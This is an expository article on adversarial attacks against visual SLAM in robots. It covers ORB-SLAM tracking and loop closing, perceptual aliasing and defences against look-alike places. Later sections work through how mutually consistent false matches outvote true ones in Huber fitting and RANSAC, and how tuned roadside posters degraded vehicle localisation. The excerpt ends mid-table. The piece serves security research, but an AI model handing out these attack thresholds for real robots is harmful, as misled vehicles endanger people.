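# Adversarial Attacks on Visual SLAM and the Problem of Perceptual Aliasing

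## How visual SLAM works and what counts as an attack on it

Visual SLAM (simultaneous localisation and mapping) lets a robot use camera images to estimate its own path and map its surroundings at the same time. Robot vacuum cleaners, guided vehicles and drones use it, mostly indoors, where satellite positioning does not reach. It can be misled when different places look almost the same to the camera, which roboticists call perceptual aliasing. A person can also mislead it by deliberately altering a scene so that the software matches the wrong points or wrongly recognises a place the robot has never visited. In both cases the robot may continue with a false position and no warning. The harm a tampered scene can do depends on which processing step it affects.

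*Past, Present, and Future of Simultaneous Localization And Mapping* (Cadena, Carlone and colleagues, 2016) gives two reasons for building a map. Other tasks, such as route planning, need one, and it limits the error in the robot's estimated position. Without a map, a robot can only add up its movements from frame to frame, which is called visual odometry, and the small errors accumulate into drift. Good odometry that combines a camera with an inertial sensor (accelerometers and gyroscopes) drifts by less than 0.5% of the distance travelled, or under 5 metres per kilometre. A robot with a map can remove the drift when it returns to a place already in the map, which is called a loop closure. Cadena and colleagues compare odometry without loop closures to an endless corridor, because the map never shows that the robot has returned to an earlier place.

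A SLAM system has two parts. The front-end turns images into measurements: distinctive points, matches between them, motion estimates and candidate loop closures. The back-end finds the path and map that best fit all the measurements. Someone who alters a scene changes only what the camera sees, so any resulting errors in the path and map come from the front-end's measurements.

### One frame through ORB-SLAM

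The ORB-SLAM family is a good example to follow because its code is public and much of the attack research targets it. *ORB-SLAM* (Mur-Artal, Montiel and Tardós, 2015) introduced the first version, for a single camera. *ORB-SLAM3* (Campos, Elvira and colleagues, 2020) also handles stereo and depth cameras, inertial sensors and several maps at once, and *Augmented Reality Interfaces for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) still describes it as among the most widely adopted SLAM systems. Both versions run three processes in parallel. Tracking handles every frame, local mapping handles selected frames, and loop closing searches for places the camera has seen before.

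When a frame arrives, tracking first searches it for corners, which are small spots where brightness changes sharply and which the software can find again from a slightly different viewpoint. Mur-Artal and colleagues extract 1,000 corners from images of ordinary resolution and 2,000 from the wider images of a car benchmark. They repeat the search at eight image sizes, each 1.2 times smaller than the last, so that a corner still turns up when the camera moves nearer or farther. They also divide the image into a grid and try to take at least five corners from every cell. This matters for security because it prevents a small, busy pattern from supplying all the features in the picture. Xu, Deng and colleagues observe in *Controllable Spoofing Attacks on Visual SLAM in Robotic Vehicles* that this spreading and later filters discard many of the adversarial points crowded inside one patch.

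For each corner, the software computes a descriptor, a string of 256 bits in which each bit records which of two nearby pixels is brighter. It compares two corners by counting the positions at which their strings differ. This count, called the Hamming distance, is 0 for identical strings and around 128 for two strings of random bits. Computers can calculate it very fast, which is one reason ORB-SLAM runs without a graphics processor. Because a descriptor covers only a small neighbourhood, the corners of two identical window frames produce nearly the same string, as do a corner and a good copy of it on another wall.

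The tracker can usually tell such copies apart by position. It assumes the camera is still moving as it did between the previous two frames and uses that motion to predict the camera's pose (its position and orientation). It then projects the map's 3D points into the image from the predicted pose, looks for corners near each projected point, and takes the one at the smallest Hamming distance. If it finds too few matches, it widens the search. Xu and colleagues describe one more filter in the systems they studied. The software sorts matches into twelve 30-degree bins by how far each corner seems to have rotated, and keeps the three fullest bins.

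The tracker then corrects the predicted pose by minimising the reprojection error. For a map point $j$ at 3D position $X_j$, seen in frame $i$ from camera pose $T_i$, Mur-Artal and colleagues define it as

$$e_{ij} = x_{ij} - \pi(T_i, X_j)$$

where $x_{ij}$ is the pixel at which the matched corner lies, and $\pi$ is the camera's projection, which computes the pixel at which the point ought to lie. In words, it is the gap in the image between where a point appears and where it should appear if the pose and the map were right. The software looks for the pose that makes the total

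$$C = \sum_{i,j} \rho_h\!\left(e_{ij}^{T}\,\Omega_{ij}^{-1}\,e_{ij}\right)$$

as small as possible. $\Omega_{ij}$ is a covariance that gives less weight to corners found in the shrunken images, where a pixel covers more of the scene. $\rho_h$ is the Huber function, which grows more slowly once an error is large, so that one wild match cannot drag the pose far.

For example, suppose a camera with a focal length of 500 pixels looks at points 5 metres away. If one matched corner sits 10 pixels to the right of its true place, the other matches outweigh it. If every matched corner sits 10 pixels to the right, the pose that fits best is 10 cm to the left of the true one (500 × 0.1 / 5 = 10), or turned by about one degree, and the remaining error is close to zero. A low reprojection error therefore means that the matches agree with one another and with the map, but they can still all be wrong.

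After this first estimate, the tracker takes more map points from stored frames that share points with the current view, projects them into that view, and optimises the pose again with the extra matches. Processing ends there for most frames. The software stores a frame as a keyframe only if it adds something new. In the 2015 system, the frame must track at least 50 points, but fewer than 90% of the points in the most similar stored keyframe.

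Local mapping runs on each new keyframe. It matches leftover corners against neighbouring keyframes and triangulates them, finding where the two lines of sight meet, to create new map points. The software deletes a new point unless tracking finds it in more than a quarter of the frames where it should be visible and at least three keyframes observe it. Local bundle adjustment then minimises the same total $C$, but adjusts the poses of neighbouring keyframes and the positions of their map points together. Mur-Artal and colleagues measured a median of about 31 milliseconds to track a frame and about 300 to run local bundle adjustment, so the system can use a bad pose for some time before the slower process corrects it. A wrong match can also affect later frames, since a false map point that passes the tests becomes a reference for them.

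Loop closing compares every new keyframe with older ones. It sorts descriptors into a fixed vocabulary of "visual words", ranks the stored keyframes by word similarity, and checks geometry and neighbouring keyframes before accepting a match. A pose-graph optimisation then distributes the accumulated error around the loop. On one drive from KITTI, a benchmark recorded from a car, Mur-Artal and colleagues measured a trajectory error of 48.8 metres without the loop closure at the end and 8.4 metres with it.

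The system loses tracking when too few matches survive. It then attempts relocalisation, searching its stored keyframes for one that resembles the current view and trying to compute a pose from it. If that fails for a while, ORB-SLAM3 sets the old map aside, starts a new one, and merges the two when the camera returns to an area covered by the old map. With an inertial sensor, ORB-SLAM3 treats visual tracking as lost when it tracks fewer than 15 points, then relies on the inertial readings for up to 5 seconds before starting a new map.

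### RANSAC: guess, then count supporters

Some matches are always wrong, and relocalisation and loop closing have no predicted position with which to weed them out. Both rely on RANSAC (random sample consensus), which Fischler and Bolles (1981), in *Random Sample Consensus*, introduced for fitting a model to data that contain many gross errors. The obvious alternative is to fit all the data, drop the worst points and fit again. As the course notes in MPHY0026's *RANSAC Paradigm* point out, this can fail because the bad points have already spoiled the first fit. RANSAC starts from as little data as possible:

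1. Pick at random the smallest number of matches that determines an answer. Three pairs of 3D points are enough to align two pieces of map.
2. Compute the answer from those matches alone.
3. Count how many of the other matches agree with it within a set tolerance.
4. Repeat, keep the answer with the most supporters if their number passes a threshold, and refine it using all of them.

Fisher (2002), in *The RANSAC (Random Sample Consensus) Algorithm*, shows how to calculate the number of guesses needed. If a fraction $w$ of the matches is right and each guess uses $n$ of them, the chance that $L$ guesses in a row all include a bad match is $(1-w^n)^L$. With half of the matches right and three per guess, 35 guesses bring that chance below 1%. With eight per guess, which ORB-SLAM uses for one of its two models when it builds a first map from two images, 1,177 guesses are needed.

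This calculation only ensures that a clean guess will occur. Whether that guess wins depends on whether the wrong matches agree with one another. Campos and colleagues describe each match that supports a hypothesis as a vote for it. Suppose 40 matches out of 100 are right. If the other 60 are scattered, each wrong answer gets only a few votes and the true one wins with 40. If the 60 agree, because two corridors are identical or because someone copied part of one wall onto another, the false answer wins by 60 to 40. Roboticists call such false measurements mutually consistent outliers.

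### Learned replacements for parts of the pipeline

Neural networks can take over some of these steps. The smallest change is a learned feature detector, where a network supplies the points and descriptors and ordinary geometry is used for the remaining steps. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on CNN-based SLAM Algorithms* (Gkeka, Sun and colleagues, 2025) attacks one such system, GCN-SLAM, which finds features with a convolutional network named GCNv2 and uses the back-end of ORB-SLAM2 for everything after that. Learned visual odometry replaces more of the steps. A network takes successive frames and outputs the camera's motion, doing some or all of the matching and pose optimisation internally. In its purest form, a pose-estimation network outputs the camera pose directly from an image or a pair of images.

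A classical system can list its matches and count how many of them a pose explains, but a network that outputs only a pose provides no matches to check. An attacker who has a copy of a network can also calculate which small changes to the pixels alter its output the most. GCN-SLAM's features are vulnerable to this kind of attack, but the system still checks the matches geometrically.

### Measuring the damage

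Most studies report a root-mean-square trajectory error. Sturm, Cremers and colleagues proposed it together with a benchmark of recordings from a colour-and-depth camera, and their university's own evaluation page, TUM's *Submission form for automatic evaluation of RGB-D SLAM results*, recommends it for visual SLAM. In the notation of *A Group Theoretic Metric for Robot State Estimation Leveraging Chebyshev Interpolation* (2024) it is

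$$\mathrm{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left\|\mathrm{trans}\!\left(Q_i^{-1}\,S\,P_i\right)\right\|^2}$$

with $Q_i$ the true pose at moment $i$, $P_i$ the estimated pose, and $\mathrm{trans}$ the part of the difference that concerns position. One takes the distance between the true and the estimated position at every moment, squares the distances, averages them and takes the root. A companion measure, the relative pose error, compares only the motion over a short interval. As *Visual SLAM with DEM Anchoring for Lunar Surface Navigation* (2026) puts the division of labour, it captures local drift, while the trajectory error captures the discrepancy over the whole path.

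The transformation $S$ shifts and rotates the whole estimated path until it lies as close as possible to the true one. For a single camera, which cannot determine absolute size, it also rescales the path. This alignment removes any error that displaces the entire run by the same amount. *Comparing Trajectories from Positions Alone* (2026) notes that the alignment is also highly sensitive to outliers. One badly wrong stretch can therefore tilt the fit and add error to stretches that were accurate.

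An error in metres means little without the error of a clean run on the same route. Campos and colleagues report that ORB-SLAM3, using stereo and inertial sensors, has an average error of 3.5 cm on a set of indoor drone flights and errors of roughly 10 to 70 metres on some long outdoor sequences, all without any attack. They take the median of ten runs, arguing that it represents a robust system fairly but not one whose results vary a lot between runs. Because a median can hide rare failures, anyone concerned about them needs to see all ten results.

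Tracking loss needs its own measure, usually the percentage of frames for which the system produced no pose. Gkeka and colleagues fill these gaps with the last known pose when they compute trajectory error, and in their results the two measures can differ widely. On one recording, mild tampering with the images left about 76% of frames untracked, yet the average error rose only from 0.21 to 0.30 metres. On another, the same strength of tampering lost no frames but raised the error from 0.16 to 0.52 metres. The second case is more worrying for a moving robot because the tracking status did not reveal the problem.

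### Look-alikes, bad conditions and deliberate changes

Similar numbers can have different causes. Places may look alike by nature, as identical corridors do. Fog, rain, darkness or a dirty lens may degrade the images. Or a person may have altered the scene. The literature does not always distinguish these causes. *SLAM Adversarial Lab* (2026), for example, uses "adversarial" for weather, lens damage and video compression, with no attacker involved. Its tests are still useful because they show how abruptly a system can fail. Tracking with ORB features was stable in heavy rain of 50 mm per hour and failed completely at 200 mm per hour.

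Bad conditions mainly remove or blur features, which typically causes lost tracking. Look-alikes leave the features sharp but supply wrong matches that agree with one another, which typically causes false recognition. An attacker can cause either failure and choose where it happens. A thousand kilometres of driving without a false loop closure is therefore hardly any evidence about an attacker who picks the one junction where two streets already nearly match, though it is decent evidence about weather and look-alikes on those roads.

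### What the attacker knows and can touch

Researchers classify attackers by what they know about the target. A white-box attacker knows it completely; for a neural network, this means its architecture, parameters and training data. A black-box attacker sees at most its inputs and outputs. Gkeka and colleagues used a black-box attack on GCN-SLAM. They calculated their image changes on an ordinary image classifier they had at hand, fed the changed images to GCN-SLAM, and found a consistent effect when they swapped in two other classifiers. Xu and colleagues assume a grey-box attacker, who knows which SLAM system the robot runs and roughly its route, and can experiment with the same or similar hardware, but cannot see the robot's camera frames or configuration.

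For ORB-SLAM these grades differ little. Its code is public, so an attacker who knows that a robot runs it unmodified lacks little beyond the calibration and settings. Keeping the choice of algorithm secret is a weak defence because an attacker has few popular algorithms to guess from.

An attacker's knowledge of a system is also separate from their access to it. *Adversarial Attacks and Detection in Visual Place Recognition for Safer Robot Navigation* (2025) studies attacks on place recognition, the step that finds the stored image most likely to show the current place. Some of these attacks fit none of the three grades because the attacker needs no knowledge of the recognition method, only access to the data passing through it or to the stored reference images.

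A second distinction is between digital and physical attacks. A digital attack changes data inside the computer, such as the image file, the extracted features or the stored map. A physical attack changes the scene with a sticker, a placed object or projected light, and it must still work as distance, angle and lighting vary. Digital experiments are easier to run, and much of the evidence comes from them. Gkeka and colleagues altered recorded frames. The experiments on place recognition changed descriptors directly, for simplicity. Xu and colleagues first moved features in recorded data, but called that approach impractical in the real world and went on to physical tests. A digital result shows how the estimator responds to altered data, but not whether any object in a room could produce that data. An attacker who can rewrite the image stream is primarily a computer security problem.

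### Five results

Xu and colleagues examine tracking, local mapping and loop closing and find a vulnerability in each. An attack can have one or more of five outcomes.

1. A shifted position. Enough matches move together that the best-fitting pose is a false one. When Xu and colleagues displaced a subset of features slightly over 50 consecutive frames of a KITTI drive, the estimated path departed from the true one.
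2. Lost tracking. Too few matches remain for a pose, and the system has to relocalise or start a new map. Deleting most of the features in another KITTI test made the software crash.
3. A corrupted map. Good map points disappear because the camera stops seeing them often enough, or false points pass the tests and stay. The error then waits in the map for the next visit.
4. A false loop closure. The system accepts that it has returned to a place where it has never been, and the correction bends the map to fit. Xu and colleagues consider this especially dangerous, because the optimisation carries the error across the whole map.
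5. A missed loop closure. The robot does return, the system fails to recognise the place, and drift stays uncorrected. Xu and colleagues think this hard to bring off, since every further keyframe from the same place gives the system another chance.

Of these five cases, only lost tracking shows up in the match count that the software already keeps, and a robot can respond by slowing down or stopping. In the other four, the count can stay normal while the robot keeps driving.

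## Perceptual aliasing, or why different places look alike

A robot can accept a false loop closure even in a building that nobody has tampered with. If two floors of an office block have the same corridor, with identical doors at the same spacing, a camera records nearly the same picture on both. In *Modeling Perceptual Aliasing in SLAM via Discrete-Continuous Graphical Models*, Lajoie, Hu and colleagues (2019) define perceptual aliasing as different places generating a similar visual, or more generally perceptual, footprint. They consider the resulting wrong matches arguably the main cause of SLAM failure.

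The term "perceptual aliasing" comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error. Whitehead and Ballard introduced it in *Active Perception and Reinforcement Learning* (1990). They argued that a machine that has to choose where to look will inevitably represent several different states of the world in the same way, and they showed that this destabilises the learning algorithms of the time. The usual citation is a longer article, *Learning to Perceive and Act by Trial and Error* (1991). *Reinforcement Learning with Perceptual Aliasing* gives the example of a robot that sees only forwards and should reverse only if a battery charger is behind it. Aliasing matters in reinforcement learning when the confused situations call for different actions, and in SLAM whenever the map has to keep two places apart.

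Aliasing depends on the sensor as well as the place. Cadena and colleagues point out that two rooms may look identical to a laser scanner that measures a flat slice of each, while a camera can tell them apart by appearance. But a single camera cannot measure absolute size, so it may confuse two bare rooms of the same shape and different sizes, which the scanner would distinguish.

Yu, Yang and colleagues (2025) measured the effect in *ROVER* by running either ORB-SLAM2 or the camera-and-inertial system VINS-Fusion on recordings of repetitive places, first with loop closing off and then with it on.

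| Recording | What repeats | System | Error, loop closing off (m) | Error, loop closing on (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel (simulated) | six similar rooms on one floor, each visited twice | ORB-SLAM2 | 0.67 | 2.17 |
| Warehouse (simulated) | storage racks, no place visited twice | ORB-SLAM2 | 0.56 | 15.50 |
| Escalator | four levels of a building, walked twice | VINS-Fusion | 1.14 | 2.49 |
| Cross-floor | long corridors on different floors of an office building | VINS-Fusion | 0.48 | 1.99 |

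Loop closing is meant to reduce error, but it increased error in all four recordings. Yu and colleagues picked these places because they are repetitive, so the figures do not describe an average building. The warehouse is the clearest case because the robot never revisited a place, so every loop closure was false. In the escalator recording, the error over the walk so far reached 4.73 metres partway through, when the system had placed the camera on the wrong floor, and fell to 2.49 metres by the end.

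Geometric checks do not remove the problem, because repeated corridors have the same geometry. In the office building, Yu and colleagues used a modern learned matcher and varied the number of geometrically consistent matches they required before accepting a candidate. Requiring 1,200 matches let through 98% of the false candidates, against 16% on the KITTI driving benchmark. Requiring 1,600 still let through 37% of the false candidates and rejected almost half of the true ones.

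### Why a false match costs more than a missed one

A false loop closure distorts the map, whereas a missed one leaves existing drift uncorrected. According to *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), loop-closure modules are therefore often conservative, missing some closures rather than accepting unreliable ones.

A simple rule expresses the trade. Let $p$ be the probability that a candidate loop is true, $M$ the cost of missing a true loop and $F$ the cost of accepting a false one. Accepting is the better choice when

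$$\frac{p}{1-p} > \frac{F}{M}$$

If a false closure does a hundred times the harm of a missed one, the software should accept only candidates that are more than 99% likely to be true.

Researchers therefore often report recall at 100% precision, which is the share of true loops a method finds when its threshold is strict enough to admit no false ones. A single false candidate with a very high score can sharply lower it. On the hotel recording, a neural place-recognition method called NetVLAD had an average precision of 89% but a recall at 100% precision of only 0.3%. The visual-word method that ORB-SLAM2 uses had an average precision of 99% and a recall at 100% precision of 37%.

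### A worked example

Suppose a map holds 1,000 places and the robot is equally likely to be at any of them. The prior probability that the current view shows one given stored place is then 0.001. Suppose also that the software reports a strong match with probability 0.9 if the place is the same and 0.001 if it is different. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a strong match is right:

$$P(\text{same}\mid\text{match})=\frac{0.9\times 0.001}{0.9\times 0.001+0.001\times 0.999}\approx 0.47$$

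A test that gives a false match only once in a thousand comparisons is right less than half the time when it reports a match, because each frame is compared with so many wrong places. With 999 wrong places, each with a 0.001 chance of a false match, the search returns an average of about one false strong match and 0.9 true ones per frame. If look-alikes raise the chance of a false match to 0.01, there are about ten false matches per frame, and the probability that a reported match is correct falls to about 0.08.

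Systems usually want more than one frame before they act, and ORB-SLAM's check of neighbouring keyframes is one version of this. It is easiest to follow in odds. The prior odds are about 1 to 1,000, and each strong match multiplies them by 0.9/0.001 = 900. After one match they are 0.9 to 1, which is the 0.47 above. After three successive matches, counted as independent evidence, they are

$$\frac{900^3}{1000}=729{,}000 \text{ to } 1$$

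That calculation assumes that errors in different frames are independent. Suppose all three frames show a vending machine, and the same model stands in another corridor. If the first frame matched the wrong corridor because of the machine, the second frame, taken a fraction of a second later, will very probably match it too. Given the first false match, the chance of another is about 0.9, so the second frame multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.9 = 1. The third frame does the same. After three agreeing frames, the probability is still about 0.47, as it was after the first.

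Most real cases lie between these extremes. If a wrong place that has matched once has a 50% chance of matching again, each further frame multiplies the odds by 1.8, and three frames give odds of 2.9 to 1, or about 74%. Ignoring the dependence between frames can cause very large errors. With a look-alike rate of 0.01, software that treats three frames as independent calculates odds of 729 to 1, or 99.9% confidence, while the correct figure for a repeated object is still about 8%.

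### Aliased errors arrive together

Lajoie and colleagues made the same point about loop closures. Because a robot gathers data over time, driving along a look-alike corridor produces many false closures in a row. These outliers are mutually consistent, so they can outnumber the inliers in RANSAC. Lajoie and colleagues found that no earlier method explicitly modelled this positive correlation between outliers, and they built an estimator that does.

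*Topometric Autonomous Vehicle Localization by Combining Visual Embeddings and Feed-Forward 3D Models* (2026) documents one such run. It uses two recordings of an indoor route, both under cloudy skies but with the window blinds in different positions. For a stretch of consecutive frames, the nine stored images that place recognition ranked highest all came from the wrong location, although the map contained an image taken nearby. A vote among those nine would have picked a wrong place every time. The researchers searched for this episode on purpose, so it can't be used to estimate how often such runs occur.

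Some methods try to make accidental matches less likely. In *Bag-of-Word-Groups (BoWG)*, Fei, Tian and colleagues (2025) worked on robots inside narrow pipes, where features are few and the texture repeats. Their method records which visual words occur close together, which is more distinctive than the words alone, and includes consistency over time in the similarity score. This should help where the arrangement of details differs between places, but it cannot do much for two stretches of pipe with the same arrangement.

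### What an attacker adds

In an unaltered building, the design determines which places look alike, and the resemblance is seldom exact. One door may have a scuffed frame, or one corridor a poster that the other lacks. An attacker can make the resemblance nearly exact and chooses where it occurs, for instance where a wrong position estimate would do the most harm.

In the worked example, the false-match probability of 0.001 is an average over ordinary pairs of places. For a pair that an attacker has prepared, it can be close to 0.9. A match then multiplies the odds by about 1 and gives almost no information, so the probability that the robot is at the stored place stays near 0.001 however many frames agree. The software still uses 0.001 as the false-match probability and computes odds of 729,000 to 1 that the robot is there.

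### Software that tells look-alikes apart

Much of the recent work on perceptual aliasing comes from structure from motion, which builds 3D models from collections of photographs. Researchers in that field call two images of different but similar-looking surfaces doppelgangers. *Doppelgangers* (2023) treated the problem as a yes-or-no decision and trained a neural network to judge whether two images show the same surface.

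A separate decision is necessary because ordinary matchers often fail to reject image pairs that don't overlap. *FlexGlue* (Lindenberger, Sarlin and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers train learned matchers only on overlapping pairs. Because the matchers aren't trained to reject a pair, they return many confident matches between, say, opposite facades of a symmetrical building. *Doppelgangers++* (Xiangli, Cai and colleagues, 2024) adds that matchers generally cannot use negative evidence, such as the absence of a window that should be visible in the second image.

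Xiangli and colleagues trained a small classifier on the internal features of a large, unchanged network that reconstructs 3D shape from two images. They used location data to find many of their training examples, since two images with plenty of consistent matches are probably a doppelganger pair if the cameras stood far apart. They compared their classifier with the 2023 classifier, trained on the same data, using street scenes from a source that neither had trained on. At a threshold where 99% of accepted pairs were true, their classifier found 73.6% of the true pairs and the 2023 classifier found none.

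That test had equal numbers of true and false pairs, so 99% precision means that an acceptance multiplies the odds of a true match by 99. This would raise the look-alike match's probability from 0.08 to about 0.90, provided the robot's look-alikes resemble those in the test. That is still below the 99% required when a false match is a hundred times as harmful as a missed one.

Three papers from 2026 extend this work in different ways. *XDG* (Chen, Southall and colleagues, 2026) mainly reduces computation time. Its classifier takes about 34 milliseconds per pair on a high-end graphics card, against 118 for Doppelgangers++, with similar overall accuracy. On the landmark photographs from the 2023 work, it found 70.2% of true pairs at 99% precision, up from 64.2%. On one site, its strict filtering left three separate models of 206, 120 and 61 images, while the Doppelgangers++ filter kept 450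 images in one. However, 99% of image positions in the separate models matched the recorded locations, against 86% in the single model. For a robot, stricter filtering means more missed loop closures but fewer false ones, which is usually preferable.

Lindenberger and colleagues trained a single network to match points and reject image pairs that do not overlap, and they built the first benchmark of indoor look-alikes, with 3,000 pairs from three large sites. The false pairs are images that a place-recognition network rated as similar although their views do not overlap. In one pair, the cameras were only 0.4 metres apart horizontally, but one was 7.6 metres above the other, on a different floor. The benchmark score is the chance, in percent, that a method rates a random true pair above a random false one, so guessing gives 50. FlexGlue scored 88.8. Doppelgangers++ scored 78.6, and 73.3 after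 further training on street scenes, although both versions reach about 98 on outdoor landmarks.

These indoor figures matter most for robots that work in warehouses and offices. Part of the difficulty is that indoor training photographs have no GPS tags to show when two similar images come from different places. When Lindenberger and colleagues added a small set of indoor examples, the score rose to 92.3. Even then, about one false pair in thirteen would outrank a randomly chosen true one.

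Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) use many images at once in *MVDG*. When they gave a 3D reconstruction network eight photographs of a site with two similar-looking parts, including views that connected the parts, it kept them separate. With only one image of each part, it merged them. Their classifier was slightly more accurate than Doppelgangers++ on street scenes (94.4% against 93.6%) but less accurate on landmark pairs (88.9% against 93.7%). They suspect that unreliable labels partly explain the landmark gap. They also tested SALAD, a place-recognition method, which reached 81% and 62% respectively. SALAD summarises each image separately and is not trained to distinguish similar structures.

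### Where images alone cannot settle it

Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that some image pairs are nearly indistinguishable and contain no further clue to location. A better classifier can't solve that case. If two places produce the same image with the same probability, seeing that image doesn't change the odds between them, whatever software examines it. Text doesn't always help either. Yu and colleagues report that people can find it hard to tell the corridors in their office building apart without reading the signs, and some of the signs repeat from floor to floor.

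The deciding evidence then has to come from outside the image, and a robot always has some because it has a rough estimate of its own motion. Cadena and colleagues see this as a main reason for keeping a map with real distances, since the map shows where a loop closure is plausible and helps to discard implausible ones. In the worked example, this information replaces the flat prior of 0.001 with a much lower one for places the robot could hardly have reached.

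ROVER, the method of Yu and colleagues, recomputes the whole path as if a candidate loop were true, aligns the new path with the old one, and measures the average distance between them. A true loop should correct the drift with a smooth, modest change, while a false one tends to distort the path. In the office building, ROVER recovered 88% of the true loops without accepting a false one, while the best image-based method recovered 55%. With ROVER, the warehouse error went back to 0.56 metres and the hotel error fell to 0.11 metres, compared with 0.67 metres with odometry alone.

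The method depends on accurate odometry. On the escalator recording, where odometry was noisy, ROVER recovered 62% of the true loops, slightly fewer than the best image matcher. The measure is also poor at catching nearby look-alikes, because confusing two neighbouring bays a metre apart barely changes the path. In ORB-SLAM2, the odometry and the loop candidates come from the same camera, so an altered scene can affect both. A robot that has just been switched on or has lost tracking has no recent path to compare.

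## Attacks on feature matching and tracking

ROVER can reject a false loop closure only if the robot's estimate of its own recent motion is sound. That estimate depends on matching corners between consecutive frames, which an altered scene can disrupt even if the robot never closes a loop. A repeated pattern can cause false matches, a moving object can carry many corners with it, and an obstacle can hide the few corners available to track.

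### How repeated texture makes matches slip

ORB-SLAM finds corners with a test called FAST, which compares a pixel with those around it and marks a corner if the surrounding pixels are much brighter or darker. Every dot on a sheet of identical dots passes this test, so the dots are easy to detect again, but they are almost impossible to tell apart because they all have nearly the same descriptor.

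The tracker usually separates look-alike corners by searching only around a predicted pixel. *MultiCol-SLAM* (2016), which extends ORB-SLAM to several cameras, credits this guided search with helping to make up for weak features. According to Xu and colleagues, the search radius is normally 15 pixels in ORB-SLAM2, ORB-SLAM3 and DynaSLAM, a version of ORB-SLAM2 that masks out moving objects. If the dots of a pattern are 10 pixels apart in the image, a circle of that radius around the right dot contains nine dots. The software picks the one with the smallest Hamming distance, regardless of which is closest to the predicted pixel. Since all nine descriptors are almost equal, a few bits of camera noise decide the match.

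A narrower search can still produce wrong matches. *Why does Deep Learning Improve Visual SLAM?* (2026) describes variants of ORB-SLAM3 in which a neural network replaces the descriptor comparison, and the software takes the closest feature within 2 pixels of the position it has computed. A circle that small holds only one dot, so the match is right only if the network has followed the right dot.

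*Adversary is on the Road* (2024) demonstrated the slipping on a real road. Chen, Wang and colleagues placed a pattern of identical marks at the roadside, drove past it with ORB-SLAM2 running, and plotted the matches between successive frames. The matches outside the pattern were all correct, but those inside it were wrong, even though the software used RANSAC to remove outliers.

Wrong matches do the most harm when they are shifted in the same direction. For the camera in the earlier example, dots 10 cm apart on a wall 5 metres away appear 10 pixels apart, so if most matches land on the neighbour to the right, the estimated position shifts 10 cm to the left. If the camera moves by one dot spacing between frames, every dot appears where its neighbour was, and matching each dot to the one now in its old place can hide the motion. This may have happened in one of the driving recordings that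 Chen and colleagues altered, where ORB-SLAM2 showed the vehicle stopping after 35 metres although it had driven on. They attribute the error to mismatches in general and do not analyse its direction.

Random pixel changes do not have this effect. When Chen and colleagues changed the brightness of randomly chosen pixels in driving images, ORB-SLAM2 rarely picked those pixels as features, and its map did not get worse.

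### What the usual filters catch

The rotation histogram keeps only the matches in the three fullest of its twelve 30-degree bins. This works well against scattered errors, because if wrong matches show random rotations, only about a quarter of them fall into those bins. But when a match shifts sideways along an upright pattern, the corner does not appear to rotate, so the match lands in the same bin as the correct ones and the filter keeps it.

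The robust cost limits how hard a single bad match can pull on the pose. For an error of size $r$ and a threshold $\delta$, the Huber function is

$$\rho(r)=\begin{cases} r^2 & |r|\le\delta\\ 2\delta|r|-\delta^2 & |r|>\delta\end{cases}$$

A match's influence on the fit grows with its error up to a threshold and stays constant beyond it. After fitting, the software also discards matches whose error exceeds the threshold. *MultiCol-SLAM* does this, as does the surgical camera tracker in *ORBSLAM-based Endoscope Tracking and 3D Reconstruction* (2016).

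A simplified case, in which the only unknown is the image's sideways shift, shows how these two steps work together. Suppose 120 correct matches indicate a shift of 0 pixels, 60 false matches indicate a shift of 10, and the threshold is 2 pixels. The first fit settles at 1 pixel, where the pull of the correct matches (120 × 1) equals that of the false ones (60 × 2). The correct matches then have an error of 1 pixel and are kept, while the false ones have an error of 9 and are removed. A second fit gives the true shift of 0.

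With 150 false matches, the same procedure fails. The fit settles at 8.4 pixels, where the pull of the false matches (150 × 1.6) equals the pull of the correct ones (120 × 2). The correct matches are then 8.4 pixels off, so the software discards them. The second fit gives exactly 10 pixels, with no remaining error. A good pose prediction does not help in this example, because the total cost has a single minimum, which the software reaches from any starting point.

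### When false matches outvote the true ones

RANSAC, which ORB-SLAM uses for relocalisation, fails under the same conditions. Take the same 120 honest matches and 150 false ones that agree on a different motion. The honest share is 120/270, or 0.444. With three matches per guess, the chance that all three are honest is $0.444^3 \approx 0.088$, and the number of guesses needed to draw at least one honest trio with 99% probability is

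$$L=\frac{\ln 0.01}{\ln(1-0.088)}\approx 50.1$$

which rounds up to 51. The software can make 51 guesses in very little time, so it will almost certainly consider the true motion. In those 51 guesses it will also draw about nine trios made up entirely of false matches, against four or five honest ones. The true motion gets 120 supporters and the false one gets 150, so the software returns the false one. More guesses do not help, since they only make it more certain that the false motion is among the candidates. A version that stops at the first motion with, say, 100 supporters would find the true one first only about one time in three.

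The textbook method uses three matches per guess. The original ORB-SLAM relocalises with a solver called EPnP, which needs at least four matches per guess and would therefore require 116 guesses. Campos and colleagues replaced it in ORB-SLAM3 with a solver that works for any type of camera lens. The choice of solver does not affect the final count of supporters.

The number of false matches an attacker needs depends on how many correct matches the scene supplies. A cluttered street might supply 120, so the attacker needs more than 120 false matches that agree with each other. A bare corridor might supply 40, so 41 would be enough. Hiding real corners also lowers the number needed, because it reduces the number of correct matches.

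Software can also create false matches that agree with each other. Kornia is an open-source library that can calculate how each pixel of an image affects the result of a vision algorithm. *Kornia* (2019) describes a test in which researchers took two images that do not match, chose a mapping between them, and adjusted the pixels until the matcher returned many matches that fitted the mapping. *A survey on Kornia* (2020) shows that these matches survived RANSAC. The matcher used SIFT, an older hand-designed descriptor, so the weakness is not limited to neural networks. But the researchers had full control of both image files, and the test did not involve a printed object, lighting or a moving camera.

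### Patterned posters beside the route

Chen and colleagues carried out the most extensive physical test of repeated texture with their AoR ("Adversary is on the Road") attack. They used a neural network to blend a pattern of black and white dots into ordinary pictures such as advertisements. They assume a grey-box attacker who has filmed the site beforehand and can therefore adjust the pattern to its surroundings. Posters without this adjustment affected ORB-SLAM3 only slightly, and adjustment improved the attack by 60% on average. The researchers explain that the software may not select features from an unadjusted poster.

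The researchers tested five systems. ORB-SLAM2, ORB-SLAM3 and DynaSLAM use ORB features. pl-SVO and SVO Pro work partly from image brightness directly, and pl-SVO uses line segments as well as points. The researchers ran tests with a BMW X3 at five sites, a small wheeled robot in five indoor spaces, and public driving recordings into which they digitally inserted posters.

| Test | Place | Error without posters (m) | Error with posters (m) | Ratio |
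|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | Campus | 10.17 | 14.40 | 1.4 |
| Car | Rural area | 13.92 | 25.40 | 1.8 |
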